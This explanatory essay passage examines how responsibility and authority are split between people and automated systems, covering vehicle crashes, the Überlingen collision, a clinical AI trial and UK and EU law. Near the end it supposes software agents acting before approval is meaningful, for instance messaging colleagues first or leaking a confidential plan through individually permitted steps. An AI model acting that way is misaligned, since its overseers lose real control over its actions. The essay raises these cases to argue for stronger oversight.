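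The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor safety practices and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

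The other case began in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A man was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

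The driver settled separately, and the case against Tesla went to trial. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he was looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The driver testified that he had trusted it too much.

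In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The Arizona and Florida proceedings dealt with different questions, so their outcomes do not establish that the law shifted from blaming the human in 2018 to blaming the company by 2025. The Arizona criminal case concerned only whether the driver had committed a crime, and her plea did not settle how much of the death was Uber's fault. Uber also paid a settlement, but without a public finding about its conduct. The Florida jury, by contrast, had to divide the fault into percentage shares.

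The Florida jury gave the driver twice Tesla's share, which resembles what Awad and colleagues found when both the human and the machine erred. The punitive damages suggest that jurors can still react strongly to a company's conduct. Unlike the people in the experiments, who judged a machine in a short story, the jury judged a manufacturer after hearing from lawyers and seeing weeks of evidence.

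### Whether accepting the role makes the blame fair

Someone might reply that these drivers deserved the blame they got. A supervisor who understands and accepts her job and then neglects it has let down everyone who relied on her, whatever else went wrong. Courts have taken a similar view of simpler automation. In *State v. Packin*, a 1969 New Jersey case, a driver accused of speeding blamed his cruise control, and the court held that he was still responsible for how the car was driven. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes, you could still be the one who gets sued* objects that a driver who shares control with software is no longer in full control. But the reply requires only that the supervisor knew what she had to do, was able to do it, and could have prevented the harm by doing it.

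The Tempe driver meets these conditions fairly well. Watching the road was her whole job, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The alert came far too late for anyone to react, but she could have seen the danger herself. So it seems fair to blame her for not looking.

It is less clear how well anyone could have kept watching the road, night after night, when the car nearly always drove itself correctly. Uber chose to have one person do this alone and did little to check that she was doing it. This reduces her blame somewhat, but it mainly adds to Uber's. Blaming the driver does not require excusing the company, since both can be seriously at fault for the same death. She may have been a moral crumple zone if Uber escaped blame it deserved, but she was probably not in a double bind, since nobody would have faulted her for watching the road and braking.

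The Florida driver could also have looked up, and he did not need to understand the software to know that he should. But it is doubtful whether he met the knowledge condition. If Tesla led him to believe that the car would brake for obstacles, he had accepted an easier job than the one he really had, which is a reason to divide the fault between him and Tesla, as the jury did.

The reply fails for the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed, so they could not knowingly agree to supervise it. It also fits Three Mile Island badly. The operators there knew their role and were trying to carry it out, but their instruments gave misleading readings. Their error could be called a mistake, but not neglect. Attentiveness also cannot help when a failure causes harm faster than a person can detect it and respond.

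A harder case is a supervisor who knows from the start that the job is impossible. Suppose an insurer has an employee approve 400 automated claims decisions in an eight-hour day, and checking each one properly takes five minutes. She can check only 96, so she signs the other 304 unread, and one of them wrongly denies a sick man treatment. She knew what the role involved when she accepted it, but accepting it did not give her enough time to check every decision.

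She can fairly be expected to check the most dangerous claims first and to tell her managers that she cannot check the rest. If she does neither, she is at fault. If she does both and they tell her to keep signing, she can only comply or refuse and perhaps lose her job. Some people would say she should refuse, particularly if lives depend on the claims. Even so, if she signed, her fault would be signing for a check that nobody had done, and the managers who asked her to sign would share it.

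A person can also neglect a job without causing the harm that follows. Suppose Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked truck one second before the impact, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver would have neglected her job just as badly, and her employer could justly have dismissed her. But an attentive driver would have hit Herzberg too, so it would be wrong to hold the safety driver responsible for the death. An investigator who knew about the phone and the death might easily assume that one caused the other.

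## Ways to bring authority and responsibility together

Most remedies either give the responsible person effective authority or move responsibility to whoever already has that authority. For example, the insurance employee who must approve 400 claims a day would no longer be in a double bind if she had time to check them all, or if the insurer answered for the claims she could not check.

### Machines that criticise a plan

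Woods wanted the machine to provide "informative counsel" about the user's own plan rather than offer a solution. For example, a doctor would write the treatment plan herself, and the machine would look for problems in it. It might warn her that a drug requires a kidney test she has not ordered, remind her of an allergy in the patient's notes, or list side effects to watch for.

This gives her more options than accepting or rejecting. Because she knows why she chose each step, she can weigh an objection against her reasons and change that step without starting again. She also keeps solving problems herself, which should help preserve the skill she needs to recognise bad advice.

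A few programs of this kind existed when Woods wrote. He cites Miller's ATTENDING, which critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient, and a project in which Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a consultation program to do the same. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critiquing systems for users who are unwilling to hand over decisions, and for open-ended problems that no program can fully cover. A critiquing system can be useful even with limited knowledge. For example, it may be able to warn that two drugs interact dangerously without having enough knowledge to treat the patient. But it will miss any mistake outside its knowledge, and the doctor may take the lack of a warning as approval.

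Woods also proposed displays that show the user what her plan would lead to. The flight-planning tool that Layton and colleagues tested did some of this by calculating the fuel and arrival time for any route a pilot drew. Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the same experiment more fully in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, including a fourth problem in which an isolated thunderstorm near Dallas blocked the way to New Orleans. The southern route used about 2% more fuel than the northern one, but the storm was drifting north and could grow quickly. Some pilots preferred to save fuel, and others to stay clear of the storm.

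Neither choice was a mistake. A machine that only recommends the northern route has settled this trade-off for a pilot who will answer for the result. A display that shows both the fuel and the storm's movement leaves the decision with him, but he may still look at the wrong information. In an earlier problem, some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast weather map when they needed the current one, apparently without realising which map they had open.

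The timing of the machine's contribution matters too. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, which covers 27 airline dispatchers and the 30 pilots, reports that a computer's recommendation can change how people assess a situation if they see it early in their own thinking. This is a reason for the machine to wait until the user has a plan. The finding supports critiquing only indirectly, because no version of the tool criticised a plan.

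### A trial of a checking tool in Kenya

A much larger test took place in the clinics of Penda Health, a primary care company in Nairobi. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. As a clinical officer types her notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which looks for errors and raises a red alert if it finds a serious one. The tool also suggests diagnoses and treatments, but it does so in response to what the clinician has already written. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which she would have missed "on any other day".

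Sharman, Hicks and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of the team came from OpenAI and Penda Health, which both had an interest in the result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and rated the tool's users better on diagnosis, treatment plans and notes. The odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher with the tool.

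Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure, but the result was also compatible with no effect. Failures were so rare that the trial could not have detected a small benefit.

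The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert. They rated the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%.

| What the clinician did with the advice | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. They had not examined the patients, so some of these responses may have been better than the experts judged. Still, the clinicians had the power to reject the advice, and the finding suggests that they often used it badly. Agweyu and colleagues point out that nobody required the clinicians to follow the advice or rewarded them for doing so.

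A critique can also make the clinician easier to blame. If a patient comes to harm after she dismisses a red alert, the warning will be in the record. If she protects herself by accepting every criticism, the machine is effectively writing the plan. A clinic could reduce the pressure to agree by letting her record a short reason for disagreeing and judging that reason by what she knew at the time.

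The trial showed that a machine can improve clinicians' plans without taking the decision from them. It did not examine blame, and it compared the tool with no tool rather than with a machine that issues solutions. Woods's claim that machines that critique people's plans make better partners than machines that issue solutions therefore remains largely untested.

### Collision alarms and the air traffic controller

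Aviation has a rule that moves responsibility when authority moves. Air traffic controllers are normally responsible for separating the airliners under their control. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the controller. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

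Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre once it leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory, or once its pilot reports one. After such a report, he must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot says the conflict is over, so he does not answer for separation during a manoeuvre that he can't direct. He becomes responsible again when he acknowledges that the crew has returned to its clearance, or when the crew, while returning to it, accepts a new clearance from him.

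The rule works only if everyone knows whose instruction comes first. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment and the main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend.

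Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The German investigators found that the rules on collision avoidance were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against a collision and the automatic system as an additional aid. The crew had seconds to choose between the controller and the system, and could have been at fault for disobeying either. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow the system's advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's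 instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who follows the advisory can now defend that decision whatever the outcome.

The rule on responsibility could not have helped the Zurich controller much, because he did not know about either advisory. A controller can stop being responsible for an aircraft without realising it, and keep giving instructions that make things worse. The rule also leaves controllers answerable for mistakes that create a conflict. In January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan mixed up two flight numbers and told the wrong airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed him rather than their collision-avoidance system, and about 100 people were injured when the pilot swerved to miss the other aircraft. Japanese courts convicted the trainee and his supervisor.

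In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including three managers, over the Überlingen collision. For years, the company had tolerated leaving one controller alone at night, and its managers had much more power to change that than the controller on duty did.

### The person in the driving seat

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, takes a similar approach to cars. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road in case they need to step in. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and regulators can fine that company or withdraw the car's authorisation.

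The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While an authorised car is driving itself, this person generally cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how it drives. If the car runs a red light, regulators pursue the company. The user must still be fit to drive and is responsible for things such as insurance and children's seat belts. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer must compensate people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

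The car may issue a request for the user to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. It must give the user enough time to respond and, if the user doesn't, handle the situation safely, for instance by stopping. The user loses the protection once the time to respond runs out. The user therefore has to notice a clear request, which is much easier than watching for hours for a fault that may never occur.

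The protection would not have covered the Uber safety driver in Arizona, whose job was to watch the road. It also would not cover drivers who, like the Tesla driver in Florida, use a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. The double bind is most likely with these systems, and the Act deals with them mainly by restricting marketing that could make drivers think a car drives itself. A dispute could also arise when a user takes over seconds before a crash that the car had already made hard to avoid.

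These protections are not yet available to ordinary drivers. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government scheduled full implementation for the second half of 2027. It is too early to know how regulators and courts will handle disputed takeovers.

### A legal duty to give overseers authority

The European Union's AI Act is meant to strengthen the overseer instead. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Another article requires makers to design these systems so that an overseer can override or stop them.

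The duty falls on the employer, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching it. This could help an overseer in a double bind. If a bank makes an employee sign off on the computer's credit decisions but disciplines her whenever she changes one, she can argue that the bank never gave her the authority the law requires.

The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

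The article does not define how much authority is enough. An employer could send an overseer on a course, write in her job description that she may override the system, and still give her 400 decisions a day to check. Whether this breaks the law may depend on whether "support" includes time. Regulators could fairly easily determine whether she has enough time by comparing the number of decisions with the time a proper check takes.

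Authority also depends on what the overseer believes will happen if she uses it. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, points out that an operator can understand a situation accurately and still be unsure whether she may act. Chirgwin's example is an imagined control room for self-driving mine trucks. The trucks stop or change route without explanation, and operators who supervise more than 20 of them don't know when to step in and when to let the system resolve the problem itself, and they fear being blamed if they do step in.

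In Chirgwin's improved version, the screen shows why a truck has stopped and whether the operator may observe, intervene or call someone else. Managers promise not to blame operators for interventions made in good faith. Nobody has tested this framework in a real mine, but unlike a stop button or a training certificate, it deals with the fear of blame.

### Approving what software agents do

Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, often ask a person for permission before they act, but this may not be enough to keep the person in charge. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated requests can burden users, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't work if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Their overview includes no measurements of how often these problems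 occur.

One example is a personal assistant with access to someone's email and calendar. Its user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. If it asks her about everything, it saves her little work, but if it never asks, it may cancel the wrong meeting.

Suppose the machine asks a user whether it may delete 1,200 old files. She can click "yes" or "no", so she formally controls the decision. But one folder may contain the only copy of a contract, and the request doesn't mention it. To find out, she would have to look through the files herself. She is in the same position as the doctor who could only accept or reject a computer's diagnosis. If she clicks "yes", the record will show that she approved the deletion.

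A request can also come too late. The agent may tell three colleagues that a meeting is moving before it asks whether to cancel the room. Saying no then doesn't restore the original arrangement. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want agents to consider whether an action is reversible, whether the person is available, and what problems a delay would cause.

A simple calculation shows how requests can undermine each other. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *H* the harm it would do, *q* the probability that the user would spot the mistake if asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile when

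*pqH* > *c*.

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being wrong and would then do $500 of harm, and interrupting the user to ask for approval costs $1. If she reads requests carefully and would spot 80% of mistakes, asking prevents $8 of expected harm. If she gets so many requests that she would spot only 5%, asking prevents only 50 cents of expected harm and is no longer worth the interruption, even though the action is just as risky as before.

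Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting users limit an agent's choices without having to specify every action. A user could allow the agent to read her calendar and draft messages, but not to spend more than $50, delete anything permanently or write to people outside her company. She sets these limits when she has time to think, and they still apply while she is asleep. The agent would then ask her only about the few actions that cross a limit, and give her enough information to judge them.

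An agent can stay within its limits and still do harm through a series of permitted steps. For example, ten emails to colleagues may each be acceptable but together reveal a confidential plan. The user also needs to be able to see what the agent has done and stop it partway through. Even with these tools, she may be unable to judge specialist work. A shop owner who is responsible for accounts that an agent prepared may need an accountant's help more than another approval button.

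### Delegation and useful redundancy

A person responsible for a task needs effective authority over it but does not have to carry it out. A captain can remain responsible for steering done by an autopilot, and an electrician for work done by an apprentice.

Effective authority is harder to check than the number of mismatches, because it depends on how much time and knowledge a person has and on the consequences of saying no. A chart of who does what doesn't show these, so a designer may have to watch people at work or test them in a simulator.

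Having two agents do the same job can also be worthwhile. Woods thought redundancy might suit tasks in which people are inconsistent or forget things. A pharmacist who checks a dose after a computer has checked it may catch an error the computer missed. Redundancy becomes dangerous if each party relies on the other, or if they disagree and nobody has decided which one prevails. At Überlingen, the controller and the collision-avoidance system were both meant to prevent a collision, but their combined instructions led two aircraft to collide.

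### Tasks too fast for a person

Some decisions have to happen faster than a person can make them. Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, give the example of a driver who can steer around a slowing car if she has enough time, but not when time is short. They cite a principle from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his colleagues that an agent's authority to control something should not exceed its ability to control it. By this principle, a driver with half a second to react should not have sole control of the brakes.

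Mandischer and colleagues go further and expect that, in most teams of the kind they study, the machine will decide how to share control with the person. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Flemisch's principle, but cite research by Fügener and colleagues in which teams of people and AI performed better when the AI decided who should be in control. They leave open whether a person in such a team might be responsible for more than she has the authority to control.

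A driver whose car takes over in the half-second before a crash might well be in a double bind, unless responsibility moves along with authority. The law can let the car act in that half-second and hold the manufacturer responsible for how the car brakes. The driver can still answer for decisions she had time to make, such as setting out in thick fog or ignoring a warning that a sensor was dirty. Woods accepted automated decisions where the environment is too dangerous for people, so his argument doesn't require a person to control every action.

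This reply works less well for someone whose employer made the earlier decisions. A delivery driver who must use the company's van and its software has no real choice about whether to trust them. The company should answer for putting the van on the road, and the driver only for what she could notice and report.

### Whether less liability means less attention

A driver who can't be prosecuted for a crash may stop paying attention. In several experiments, students checked a machine more carefully when they were accountable for their accuracy. If a car still needs someone to watch it, removing that person's liability could lead to deaths.

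But attention is valuable only if it can prevent harm. Suppose a fleet of automated cars would have 100 dangerous failures a year, and a watching driver can prevent a crash in half of them. If the threat of prosecution keeps a third of drivers watching, it prevents about 17 crashes a year. Now suppose the company takes over the liability and all the drivers stop watching. The change saves lives if it leads the company to remove more than 17 of the 100 failures, and leads to more deaths if the company removes fewer.

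These numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. The case for moving liability is stronger if people monitor the machine poorly, can't do much when they notice a failure, and the company can fix its software. It is weaker if the company would have fixed the same faults anyway, or if it can pass the cost on to customers and carry on as before.

The British Act avoids some of this problem by requiring the car to be safe without a watching driver before removing the driver's liability. If a regulator approved a car too early, drivers would stop watching before the car could drive safely without them. Where a job still depends on a person watching the machine, her employer can keep her accountable for paying attention during a shift of reasonable length, and take responsibility for failures that even an attentive person would have missed.
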